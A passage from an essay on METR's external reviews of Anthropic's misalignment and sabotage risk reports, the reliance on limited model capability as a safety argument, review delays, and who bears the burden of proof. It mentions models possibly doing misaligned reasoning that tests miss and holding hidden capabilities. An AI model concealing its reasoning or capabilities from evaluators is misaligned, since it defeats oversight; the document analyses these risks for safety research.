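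METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part, but made no redactions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It found the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

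In effect, METR used a rule-out argument about models that already exist. An AI too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims, so the reviewer doesn't have to find out what they are. METR had reasoned similarly a year earlier, in its October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4. METR (2025) thought the model could in theory be doing a good deal of misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss, but considered this unlikely, partly because the model's capabilities were limited.

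In its May review, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic about the risk from automated R&D if it had relied only on the company's report. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed with the conclusion only because later evidence, including its own tests, showed that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research on its own in key fields.

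These judgements were probably correct, and it is reasonable to rely on a model's weakness while it is weak. But this kind of safety argument stops holding as capabilities grow, whereas a good monitoring system may keep working on the next model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes. Reviews also come late. METR's October review appeared about three months after the period it covered. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the best model's horizon nearly doubles in that time, so the margin between what a model can do and what would be dangerous has to be wide enough to cover the growth that happens before anyone reads the review.

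When the margin gets too thin, someone has to bear the burden of proof. If the company must show that a dangerous milestone is out of reach, Cotra's March statement means that it can no longer do so by pointing to a trend and must show that its safeguards would work. If critics must instead show that the milestone is near, a 10% probability will never be enough, and development will continue until it is too late to matter. Anthropic once put more of the burden on itself. The critic whose list Mowshowitz reproduces says that the latest version of its safety policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He has a case, because a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful ones. But the change also means that failing to show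 that the risk is low no longer has a fixed consequence.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to argue about who should verify such claims. Companies' statements about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AIs that improve AI research could suddenly become far more capable. She wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge the conclusions. METR's November assessment is still far from that, because its redactions remove evidence that outsiders would need to estimate how much longer Anthropic's models will be too weak to be dangerous.
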